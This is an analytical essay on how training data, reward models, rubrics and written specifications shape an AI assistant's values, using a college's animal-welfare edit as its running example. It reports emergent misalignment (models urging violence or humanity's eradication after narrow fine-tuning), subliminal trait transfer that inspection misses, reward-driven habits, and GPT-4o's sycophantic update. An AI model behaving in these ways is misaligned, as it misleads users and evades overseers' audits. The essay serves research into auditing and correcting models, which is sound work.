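Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, made an edit very close to the college's. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's open-weight assistant, on about 3,000 documents that a Gemini model wrote in the style of institutional reports. To vary the documents, they filled a template from lists of 50 institutions, 40 subject areas and eight document types. The template linked concern for other creatures to helpful AI assistants and presented attention to welfare as part of competent decision-making. None of the documents told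 the reader to care about animals. The researchers trained a second copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

The researchers' test, ANIMA, has 26 questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife and city planning. Another model marks each answer pass or fail on whichever of 13 criteria apply. One criterion is whether the answer mentions large-scale harm to animals when the question doesn't. The copy trained on documents scored 76.8%, and the copy trained on questions and answers scored 40.4%.

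The comparison between the two formats was uneven. Training on conversations usually counts only the assistant's replies, so the copy trained on documents learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens and the copy trained on conversations from 0.19 million, a 27-fold difference. The same team developed the test alongside the training documents, and nobody has yet checked the judge model's scores against those of human experts. The result is better evidence that a small, cheap set of documents can change the value than that documents are inherently the better format.

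Training on the documents about animals produced no significant change on tests of power-seeking, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) or common-sense reasoning, and the assistant didn't start extending moral concern to things that plainly can't suffer. It did show more compassion towards people than a control model, even though the documents never mentioned people. Brazilek and Tidmarsh had trained the control on documents about urban density, to check that other policy-like documents wouldn't have the same effect. The copy trained on the animal documents did slightly worse than the copy trained on questions and answers at raising animal welfare unprompted and at offering less harmful alternatives, and those two behaviours are most of what the college wants.

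Its lead also didn't last. Brazilek and Tidmarsh went on to train both copies on ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with animals.

| Unrelated examples since the edit | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

By the last row, the difference was no longer significant. The researchers suspect that the score in the right-hand column rose because the two sets of conversations were structured differently. A year's syllabus could easily supply 5,000 examples, so the first time the college updated the assistant, it might lose most of what it had gained.

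Brazilek and Tidmarsh think their result differs from Tice's because they trained a finished assistant on their documents, while Tice trained models on documents before making them assistants. That may be part of the reason, but in another of their experiments they started from the base version of Llama, and ordinary fine-tuning greatly reduced the effect there too, though a round of reinforcement learning from another model's ratings did not. The amount of text may matter as much as the order, since even Tice's late version was trained on about a hundred times as many tokens on its subject.

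### Which stage sets the values

If later fine-tuning can undo an edit so quickly, fine-tuning data may be the better place to make one. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) tracked Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights through post-training. At regular intervals, each model answered 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supporting, neutral or opposed.

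Most of the change in the models' values came from supervised fine-tuning, and it came early in that stage. When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first 9% of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, became more supportive of immigration instead. In each case the model picked up the slant of its training data. About 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. People built and used both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, not to set their views on immigration.

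Later training on standard preference data changed much less, although one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. Bhatia and colleagues found that the better and worse answers in such data usually take the same position and differ in style. When they wrote pairs that took opposite sides, direct preference optimisation raised support on immigration by 0.53 in a model that already leaned towards support, but moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. Reward models are also trained on this kind of data, and the lack of contrast matters there too.

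Evidence from a much larger system supports the same conclusion. Google DeepMind compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had been through only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The production and earlier-stage versions behaved much alike on tests of unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating at coding tasks. Google DeepMind doesn't claim that this holds for other companies' models.

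Fine-tuning data is easy to change and strongly affects the model's values, but data that others add, including next year's syllabus, can also change those values. The college would do better to keep the animal documents in its training set permanently and mix them into every update. Brazilek and Tidmarsh similarly conclude that values taught through documents may need to be deliberately preserved.

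### How much a reader of the data can foresee

A person reading Alpaca closely might have noticed its agreeable tone and guessed the effect. Other effects are much harder to guess.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). It suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and they have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial tips and wrong answers to mathematics problems.

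Domingues and colleagues measured the effect systematically by training eight open-weight models on each of 13 such datasets. For 12 of the datasets they also trained a twin on the same prompts with good answers. They then tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, leaving out any test item on the same subject as the training data. If a model misbehaved at a rate r before training and r′ after, they scored the shift as

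Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

so that a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5, half of the possible increase. The twins barely changed, which means that the bad answers were responsible rather than the topic. But the average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Part of the first figure may reflect a general loss of ability, and the second may be low because the training method reached fewer parts of that model. Even so, the same files had very different effects on different models, and nobody could have predicted this by reading the files alone.

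Harmless-looking data can also cause some broad misalignment. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that 5.9% of coherent responses were misaligned after training on unusual aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. Another team had reported 4.0% for insecure code. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some.

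Some of this may be fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but most of that effect came from a difference in answer length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could push models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. It is therefore hard to read a model's values from its training data, because a property as superficial as length can alter the result.

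The usual test for emergent misalignment can also miss it. Most studies ask a model the same eight open questions and count the bad answers. In Domingues's experiments, models trained on insecure code averaged zero on those questions, despite a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. So if the college tests only whether its edited assistant talks about hens, it could miss a change in how the assistant treats people.

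Subliminal learning is a more extreme case, because the data contains no visible trace of what the model will learn. Alex Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and asked it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They discarded replies containing anything but numbers and separators, trained a second copy of the model, the student, on 10,000 of the rest, and asked the student about its favourite animal. When the teacher had been told it loved wolves, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% under the model's default system prompt, and to as much as 97.9% when the researchers trained and tested the student with a prompt that called it ChatGPT.

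Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on conditions an editor might not think to check. It appeared with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, but vanished when they trained all the weights. The test also had to use the same system prompt as training. Without that prompt, the student mentioned wolves at most about 13% of the time. Llama 3.1 didn't show the effect at all.

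The effect is most reliable when teacher and student come from the same model, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which a trait passed between different models when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects. DeepMind's experiment with dates used two different Gemini models, and the researchers regard the result as evidence against a subliminal explanation in that case. A trait could pass between models by more ordinary means, such as mild versions of the behaviour scattered through the answers.

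The college is more exposed to this than a large developer, since it would probably use LoRA and have another model write its documents. The choice of that model matters in any case. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave the same templates to three models, Gemini's documents led to a score of 46.7% on ANIMA, Claude's to 38.4% and Grok's to 37.3%. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that ordinary inspection of data would miss a subliminal signal, but they found traces of it in the gradients, the changes that the data would make to a model's weights. An auditor might therefore detect the signal by running the data through the model.

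### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

Data attribution starts from something a model does and looks for the training examples responsible. The simplest method is to search for examples that share words with the model's answer. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that this can work as well as far more elaborate methods for finding the source of a fact. It is much less useful for finding the source of a value, which may show in answers that have no words in common.

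The main alternative is the influence function, which estimates how a behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, write the influence of an example z on a behaviour f as

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Here θ is the model's weights, and f might be the average log-probability the model gives to a set of answers showing concern for animals. L(z, θ) is the model's error on the example, and its gradient ∇L points in the direction that raises that error fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign. H describes how sharply the total error on the training data curves around the current weights, so multiplying by its inverse adjusts the change in the weights for how much it would raise the error on the other examples. Multiplying by ∇f converts the change in the weights into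 a change in the behaviour. A positive score means that giving the example more weight should strengthen the behaviour. Nobody can calculate H exactly for a large model, so researchers approximate it.

The formula describes a tiny change in the weight of one example, but an editor wants to make large changes to many. Luo and colleagues tested how such changes affect a model's willingness to say that it can't answer a question. They ranked the fine-tuning examples of four models by influence, picked 2.5% of them from the ends of the ranking, and retrained the models after changing these examples. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers reliably increased or decreased the behaviour, and had a larger effect than rewriting the same number of random examples. Influence scores were therefore a good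 guide to which examples to edit, even though they predicted the effect of deletion badly.

DeepMind's researchers suggest this is because attribution methods usually estimate the effect of removing a few examples. That works when a behaviour depends on those few. But if any large enough portion of the data would produce the behaviour, removing a few examples changes nothing, and no example is responsible in the sense the method assumes. The assistant's neglect of animals is probably a behaviour of this second kind.

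Attribution does better when the harmful examples are distinct. Kowal and colleagues trained models on equal mixtures of harmful and harmless examples and scored how "evil" the models were. Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining substantially lowered the score. Ranking 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with influence functions and 57 seconds with a much simpler method that often did about as well. The simpler method measures how strongly each example activates a direction in the model associated with the trait. At those rates, ranking the 2.15 million conversations in Tice's fine-tuning set on the same hardware would take about a month with influence functions and a day and a half with the simpler method.

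Pretraining data is harder to trace because there is so much of it, and because the only sure way to check an attribution is to retrain without the suspected text. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, that check alone took about 5,700 GPU-hours. Newer methods may need less checking. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports strong agreement with models retrained from scratch. But methods can disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever one supports their claim. Even a correct attribution may not tell an editor what to do next, because the examples that influenced a model most in the past need not be the best ones to train it on now (*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*,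 2026).

### How training data fares on the six tests

The evidence for training data's reach is better than sceptics might expect, but it comes mostly from questionnaires. The college shouldn't assume that a good score on ANIMA means better housing plans until it has tested some. Containment was good in the animal experiment and acceptable in Tice's. Emergent misalignment is a reason to test well beyond the subject of the edit, particularly if any of the new examples contain poor advice.

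Whether the documents' effect lasts depends on who trains the model next. The developer can train on the documents before post-training and then choose post-training data that doesn't erase their effect. The college can do this only if it has an earlier checkpoint and the later data, as it would with Olmo 3. If it has only the finished weights, it has to train on its documents last and repeat this after every update.

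Training data does worst on legibility, even though it is mostly ordinary text. A search may well reveal a consistent slant or the planted advertising that worried Allbery. But reading the data often isn't enough to predict what a model will do, because the same file can leave one model unchanged and corrupt another. Training data also has a correspondence problem, since publishing a dataset doesn't by itself prove that the developer used it, or used nothing else.

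Whether a third party can match the developer depends on the training stage. A third party can write 3,000 documents as easily as the developer can and train on them for a few dollars, but it still cannot pretrain a large model. There is a reasonable case for counting the later training data as part of the preferred form for changing a value, since developers do edit it and it has a strong effect. The case for including the pretraining data is weaker if the aim is to edit it, but stronger if people need to search it.

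## Reward models

Preference data often affects an assistant through a reward model, which learns from the judgements and can then score answers that nobody has judged. Because a reward model is a single file that ranks answers, it looks like a promising place to find or change an assistant's values. The college might try to edit it so that answers that consider the hens score higher, and then use it to train the assistant, but the result would also depend on which model the training starts from.

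### From comparisons to scores

A reward model usually begins as a copy of a fine-tuned language model. The developer adds a layer that turns the network's output into one number, the reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual training method. People compare two answers to the same question, and the method assumes that they choose A over B with probability

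P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

where r is the reward. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to raise the probability that the formula assigns to the choices people actually made.

The probability a reward model assigns to one answer being preferred over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a question changes none of these probabilities, so an auditor who learns that an answer about broiler chickens scored 4 can't interpret that score without seeing how other answers to the same question scored.

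The developer then uses reinforcement learning to make the assistant more likely to write answers that score well. A penalty for moving away from the starting model stops it from drifting into odd text that happens to score highly. In the notation of Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, training looks for the model π that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀).

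Here π₀ is the starting model, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. A larger β gives the reward more influence. (Rafailov and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity.) This problem has an exact solution. For a question x and an answer y,

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability of an answer is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(β × reward).

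Suppose a student asks how to house 5,000 hens, and the assistant can give only two answers. Answer A, which considers the birds' suffering, gets a reward of 1, and answer B, which ignores it, gets 0. With β = 2, training multiplies A's old probability by exp(2), or about 7.39, leaves B's unchanged, and then rescales both to sum to 1.

| Starting model's chance of giving A | A after multiplying | B | Trained model's chance of giving A |
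|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.69 | 0.50 | 88% |
| 5% | 0.37 | 0.95 | 28% |

The same reward model produced one assistant that usually considers the hens and another that usually ignores them. To make the second assistant consider the hens 88% of the time, the college would have to widen the reward gap from 1 to about 2.5. It could instead raise β, but that would also strengthen every other preference in the reward model. Actual training only approximates the formula, but the formula shows that a reward model is more like a software patch than source code, because its effect depends on what the recipient applies it to.

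### What a reward model inherits

The reward model is built on a language model, and the choice of that model affects the scores. In earlier work, Christian and several of the same colleagues had used reward models to score every possible one-word answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of these reward models on the same preference data. The one based on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one based on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

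The 2026 study tested ten leading open reward models with 2 to 27 billion weights, some based on Gemma 2 and some on Llama 3. It used 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. It then used a dictionary from psychology to identify words about agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends"). When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing.

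The averages differed moderately, by about four-tenths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). Among the ten highest-scoring words, the Gemma-based models had on average five about communion and none about agency. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 about communion and 2.33 about agency.

A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher as answers for the best thing and lower as answers for the worst, as expected if the difference reflected values. But they ranked words about authority, loyalty and sanctity higher for both, which looks more like a bias towards certain words than a difference in values.

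Christian and colleagues found the same split between agency and communion in the language models that the reward models were built on. The split appeared in the probabilities that small Gemma and Llama models gave to these words, both after instruction training and after pretraining alone. This fits the suspicion of Mazeika and colleagues that many preferences come from pretraining data.

The researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings, to see how much preference data it would take to remove the inherited bias. They later added a Qwen model from Alibaba. The table also includes reward models that another team trained.

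| Preference pairs | Models underneath | Gap between them after training |
|---|---|---|
| 77,000 (Skywork dataset) | Llama and Gemma | Narrowed in the first third of training, then stayed open |
| 13,000 to 106,000 (Unified Feedback dataset) | Llama and Gemma | Shrank with more data; took about 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate |
| Up to 106,000 | Qwen compared with Llama or Gemma | Did not close |
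| More than 630,000 (another team's models) | Llama and Gemma | Still wide |

The other team's training method deliberately preserved the original model's ability to generate text, and may have preserved its bias too. Christian's own experiments used LoRA, and training all the weights might have removed more of the bias. The result also covers only two dimensions of value. Even so, two developers who train reward models on the same 77,000 judgements can get different rankings, so the published judgements alone don't determine what a reward model rewards.

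A college can't collect 100,000 human comparisons, but it may not need that many, because most pairs in these datasets weren't chosen to contrast agency with communion. A few thousand pairs in which one answer considers the animals and the other doesn't could have a larger effect on that one value, though these experiments didn't test this.

### Auditing the scores and the data behind them

The word-ranking method also works as an audit tool. An auditor writes a question that has a one-word answer, tries each entry in the model's vocabulary as the answer, and sorts the entries by score. Because this covers every entry, it finds the highest- and lowest-scoring one-word answers and can turn up words that nobody thought to test. Auditors can also use the ranks to compare reward models whose scores run on different scales. The college could ask what matters most in a hen house and see whether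 "welfare" ranks above "yield".

An auditor without a reward model can do something similar with two language models. The formula for the trained model can be inverted, so the ratio between two models' probabilities for an answer shows what reward would have turned one into the other. Very improbable words can produce huge ratios, so Christian and colleagues weighted the logarithm of each ratio by the word's average probability in the two models. To check the measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty", and the measure ranked those ten words highest. In all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, the implied reward for moving from Gemma to Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

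Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, doubt that one-word answers reveal much about ordinary prompts. Christian and colleagues reply that searches for answers of up to nine tokens found the same broad patterns. But a housing plan is much longer than nine tokens, and a reward model could rank "welfare" first yet give no credit to a plan that provides perches.

Movva and colleagues audit the preference data instead. They convert both answers in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network, then describes each difference using about four of 32 recognisable features. A language model names the features, for example "uses emojis". A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

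They applied this to seven datasets, and one finding is directly relevant to the college's edit. In Community Alignment, a dataset meant to capture diverse values, answers that stressed sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so general hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model could still learn to give such answers lower scores everywhere, including where sustainability matters. It could learn to penalize concern for animals in the same way if that concern mostly appeared in answers to people who had asked about something else.

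The datasets also conflicted. On LMArena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, often when the other answer was unsafe. Annotators of an older dataset, HH-RLHF, marked down answers that went along with violent or illegal requests. Many developers mix the two and so train on contradictory judgements.

Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the LMArena votes and tested whether it could pick the safe answer out of four. It did so 8.9% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. After they reversed the votes on just the 1,000 pairs that showed the anti-refusal feature most strongly, it reached 46.2%, with no loss on other tests such as mathematics. This suggests that someone who can find the relevant pairs can change one value in a reward model with little harm to its other abilities.

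Their method doesn't find every preference, since the features it named gave only 67% of a full reward model's improvement over chance in predicting votes. No method can find a preference about something on which the two answers never differ, which is the lack of contrast that Bhatia and colleagues noticed. For example, if both answers in every pair ignore the hens, a reward model can't learn a preference about them.

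Other researchers have tried to make the reward model itself readable. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes one whose final layer gives a visible weight to each named feature, such as offering guidance and support. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a method that also lets people correct the model's inferences. It finds about ten to fifteen dimensions on which options differ, describes each in plain language, and shows a person what their choice seems to imply, for example that they like privacy. The person can then change "like" to "indifferent". In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people each, such edits could improve predictions of the person's later choices. But the dimensions covered only about 6% of the variation between ordinary chatbot answers. A college that edited these descriptions would be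 working on a small part of what the reward model can respond to.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in unusual detail a reward that went wrong. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. Staff looked into its verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time. With GPT-5.4 the words became much more common, and staff noticed that they were concentrated in replies to users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy".

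The system prompt for the Nerdy personality contained instructions to act as a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality. The prompt partly explained the style but not why mentions kept rising from one model to the next.

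OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with the creature words and some without. One reward stood out because it gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI had designed it to encourage the Nerdy style and had not meant to reward mentions of creatures.

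The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI had applied the reward only when that prompt was present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without it. OpenAI thinks the model carried the style over to other conversations, and that reusing its answers as fine-tuning examples reinforced it. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

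OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures such as goblins and gremlins, and filtered examples containing creature words out of the training data. Changing the reward was not enough by then, because GPT-5.5 had already started training. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress these mentions, and published a command for users who wanted to remove it.

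OpenAI doesn't report a training run in which it removed the reward and changed nothing else, so it is uncertain how much each repair contributed. The case is still good evidence about who can make such a repair. Users noticed the goblins, but finding the cause required the reward scores and the answers from training, which only OpenAI had. A third party with the finished weights could have trained the habit away without learning its cause.

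An earlier failure involved the balance between several rewards. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, then restored the previous model over about 24 hours. An auditor given only the new reward might have found nothing wrong with it, because users' ratings are often useful and the harm depended on their weight relative to the other signals.

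### When there is no single reward to publish

Some training methods leave no reward model behind. Rafailov and colleagues derived direct preference optimisation by rearranging the formula for the trained model:

r(x, y) = (1/β) × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the question.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the last term cancels. The formula for people's choices then contains only the probabilities from the model in training and from its starting point. The developer can therefore train the assistant directly on the pairs, and the assistant's weights take the place of a reward model.

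Others can still recover the reward if the developer publishes the model from both before and after this step. In the hen house example, someone who saw the chance of answer A go from 5% to 28% could calculate a reward gap of 1. But they couldn't edit that reward separately, and would have to change the pairs and train again. RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* describes direct preference optimisation as one of several interchangeable methods in a process that now runs through many rounds. Comparing the first and last checkpoints would then show the combined effect of all the rounds, without separating a reward for politeness from one for concern about animals.

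A deeper problem with working back from behaviour to a reward is that many different reward functions can produce exactly the same behaviour, so even unlimited observation may not reveal which one a system was trained on. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses this problem mathematically. The simplest kind of ambiguity is harmless, such as whether 10 has been added to every answer's reward, but another kind matters when circumstances change.

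Suppose an agent manages a poultry shed and can open the vents. During training, opening them cools the birds half the time and dampens their feed the other half. One reward function gives 1 for either outcome, while another gives 2 for cooler birds and 0 for damp feed. Opening the vents is worth 1 on average under both functions, so if leaving them shut is worth 1.5, the agent leaves them shut. If the agent is then moved to a better shed, where opening the vents cools the birds 90% of the time, opening them is worth 1 under the first function and 1.8 under the second, so only the second would lead the agent to open them.

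Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen on a large scale. Wherever the new environment responds differently to the agent's actions, a reward that fits all its old behaviour could assign almost any value to those actions. The theorem concerns agents acting over many steps and assumes that rewards can depend on what happens after each action, so it is less relevant to a chatbot that answers one question at a time. Under ideal conditions, comparing short stretches of behaviour determines the reward much more precisely than watching the agent. For instance, comparisons would show that cooler birds are worth more than damp feed, as long as both outcomes can happen in training. Real comparisons are limited in number and people make mistakes, so some ambiguity remains.

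### Rubrics and automatic graders

Many developers now supplement or replace reward models of this kind with rubrics. A rubric lists criteria and assigns points to each. Another language model, the grader, checks which criteria an answer meets, and the total points become the reward. *AMARIS* (2026) gives an example rubric that adds 1 point for acknowledging the user's premise, subtracts 2 for sycophancy and adds 3 for correctly refusing a harmful instruction. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a model write a separate rubric for each question and label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Some developers derive their criteria from a written specification.

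*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers, which makes them useful for the kind of advice the college wants to change. The change seems to have reached large systems too. Kili Technology, which sells data-labelling services, reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V4 models on hard-to-verify tasks with a grader that writes out its assessment, replacing reward models that output a single number.

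A rubric is much easier to edit than a file of weights. The college could give 2 points to an answer that points out foreseeable suffering in a farming plan, and take 2 off an answer that brings up animals in a bread recipe. With comparisons, it could only hope that the reward model would infer both rules from examples. In *Rubricon* (2026), researchers trained the same Qwen model twice, changing only the rubrics. One set led to better answers to health questions at every checkpoint tested, judged against expert-written criteria. The experiment measured answer quality rather than values, but it shows that the wording of a rubric can affect the trained model.

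A readable criterion can still be bad. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that automatically written rubrics often leave things out, combine separate qualities, count the same quality twice, or reward the opposite of what people prefer. The college could run into the second problem with a criterion such as "responsible farming advice", because an answer could earn points for disease control alone.

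The reward depends on the grader as well as the rubric's text, because the grader has to decide what counts as foreseeable suffering. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) warns that smaller models often struggle to follow complex grading instructions, so its researchers trained their grader to match the median scores of several stronger models. A grader is a language model with tendencies of its own, so it may well introduce biases like those Christian and colleagues found, although they didn't study rubric graders.

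In *Autorubric* (2026), a small training run of 50 steps cost about $12 in grading. The average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell. To test whether the assistant had only adapted to its grader, the researchers generated new answers from the original model and from the version halfway through training, and had a different model grade them. Because this changed the answers as well as the grader, the result was inconclusive. The college could afford this experiment, but it would also need people to read the housing plans, in case the assistant had only learned to insert a sentence about welfare that the grader recognises.

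### How reward models fare on the six tests

| Test | Reward model trained on comparisons | Rubric with an automatic grader |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Wide, since it scores answers on subjects nobody compared | Wide, if the grader recognises new cases |
| Containment | Unreliable; the goblins spread beyond the prompt that earned the reward | Easier to specify, but training can still spread a habit |
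| Persistence | Depends on the weights it helped to train and on any data reused from them | The same |
| Legibility | Low; audits recover parts of what it rewards | High for the criteria, lower for the grader's decisions |
| Correspondence | Hard to show, because developers combine and reweight several rewards | Hard to show without the grader and its settings |
| Parity | Low without the reward model and the checkpoint it was used on | Better, since a third party can write a rubric and hire a grader |

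OpenAI's handling of the goblin habit supports counting rewards as part of the preferred form for modifying values, because its staff changed the reward to correct the cause. They also had to edit the data and a prompt. To make the same repair, a recipient would need the reward, the relative weights of the other rewards, the data and a checkpoint from before the habit developed.

The college can change its assistant's advice without reconstructing the developer's reward. It can apply reinforcement learning to the finished weights using its own rubric, as long as the assistant already considers the hens in some of its answers. If the assistant almost never does, there will be few such answers to reward, and the college should first fine-tune it on examples that consider the hens.

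## Written specifications

Several developers use a written specification to record what a rubric should reward and what a training example should show. Of all the editable forms, a specification looks the most like source code, because people write it in ordinary language, argue about it and keep its old versions. Someone could add a paragraph about farm animals in an afternoon. Whether that changes an assistant's behavior depends on how developers use the text in training.

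### The case for the specification as source

In *The New Code*, a talk to software engineers, Grove (2025) observed that people who program with AI tend to keep the code a model writes and throw away their description of what they wanted. Grove, who worked on alignment research at OpenAI, compared this to shredding the source and carefully storing the binary. Just as decompiling a binary doesn't recover the comments or sensible variable names, someone who reads even good code has to guess what its writers were trying to achieve. A written specification keeps that information, and a team can use it to check whether its members agree.

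Grove's main example was OpenAI's Model Spec, a set of plain-text files that lawyers and product managers can edit as easily as engineers can. Each clause has an identifier that leads to a file of difficult prompts, which work like unit tests. According to The Decoder's *Code is just a lossy projection of intent*, Grove concluded that whoever writes the specification is now the programmer, even if they are a lawmaker or a marketer.

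A written specification can help people tell whether a model's behaviour is intended. When an update to GPT-4o made it flatter its users, anyone could see that this was a fault rather than a policy, because the Model Spec already contained a section against sycophancy. Nobody could have established that from the weights or from the reward that contributed to the problem.

The Model Spec has some claim to be source under the GNU Project's rule, since OpenAI keeps revising it. But source code both records what the programmer wanted and determines what the program does. A specification records what the developer wanted better than any other form, but it only partly determines what a model does, because a model has tendencies that nobody specified. For example, OpenAI never asked for goblins, and probably nobody decided how its models should rank dogs against bees. OpenAI also says the document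 is mainly for people rather than the model, and warns that it doesn't cover all of the company's training or every internal policy distinction.

### How the text becomes training data

Unlike source code, a specification can't be compiled, so developers give it to language models, which use it to write or judge the assistant's training material.

Anthropic's constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, was an early method of this kind. A model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer using a written principle, and rewrote it. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of answers using similar principles, and its choices replaced human judgements about harm in training a reward model. The principles influenced the assistant only through these critiques and comparisons.

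OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, used the policy text more directly in training the assistant. A model is given the relevant policy in its prompt and reasons about it before writing each answer. The researchers then delete the policy from the prompt and train on the reasoning and the answer, so that the assistant has to learn the policy rather than look it up. In the next stage, as Grove describes it, a grading model receives the request, the answer and the policy, and its score becomes the reward. A developer could put the whole policy in the system prompt instead, but the model would then use computing power to read it at every request.

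More recently, developers have also turned specifications into documents for a model to read during training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic does this with Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. Claude lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and splits them into several thousand subtypes, for instance a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI. It drafts documents for each subtype with the constitution to refer to, and a fresh copy of Claude reviews and rewrites every draft. The researchers asked for a range of tones, including some critical of the constitution, and told the model not to invent facts about the world. The resulting documents, some of them fictional stories, total more than 300 million tokens.

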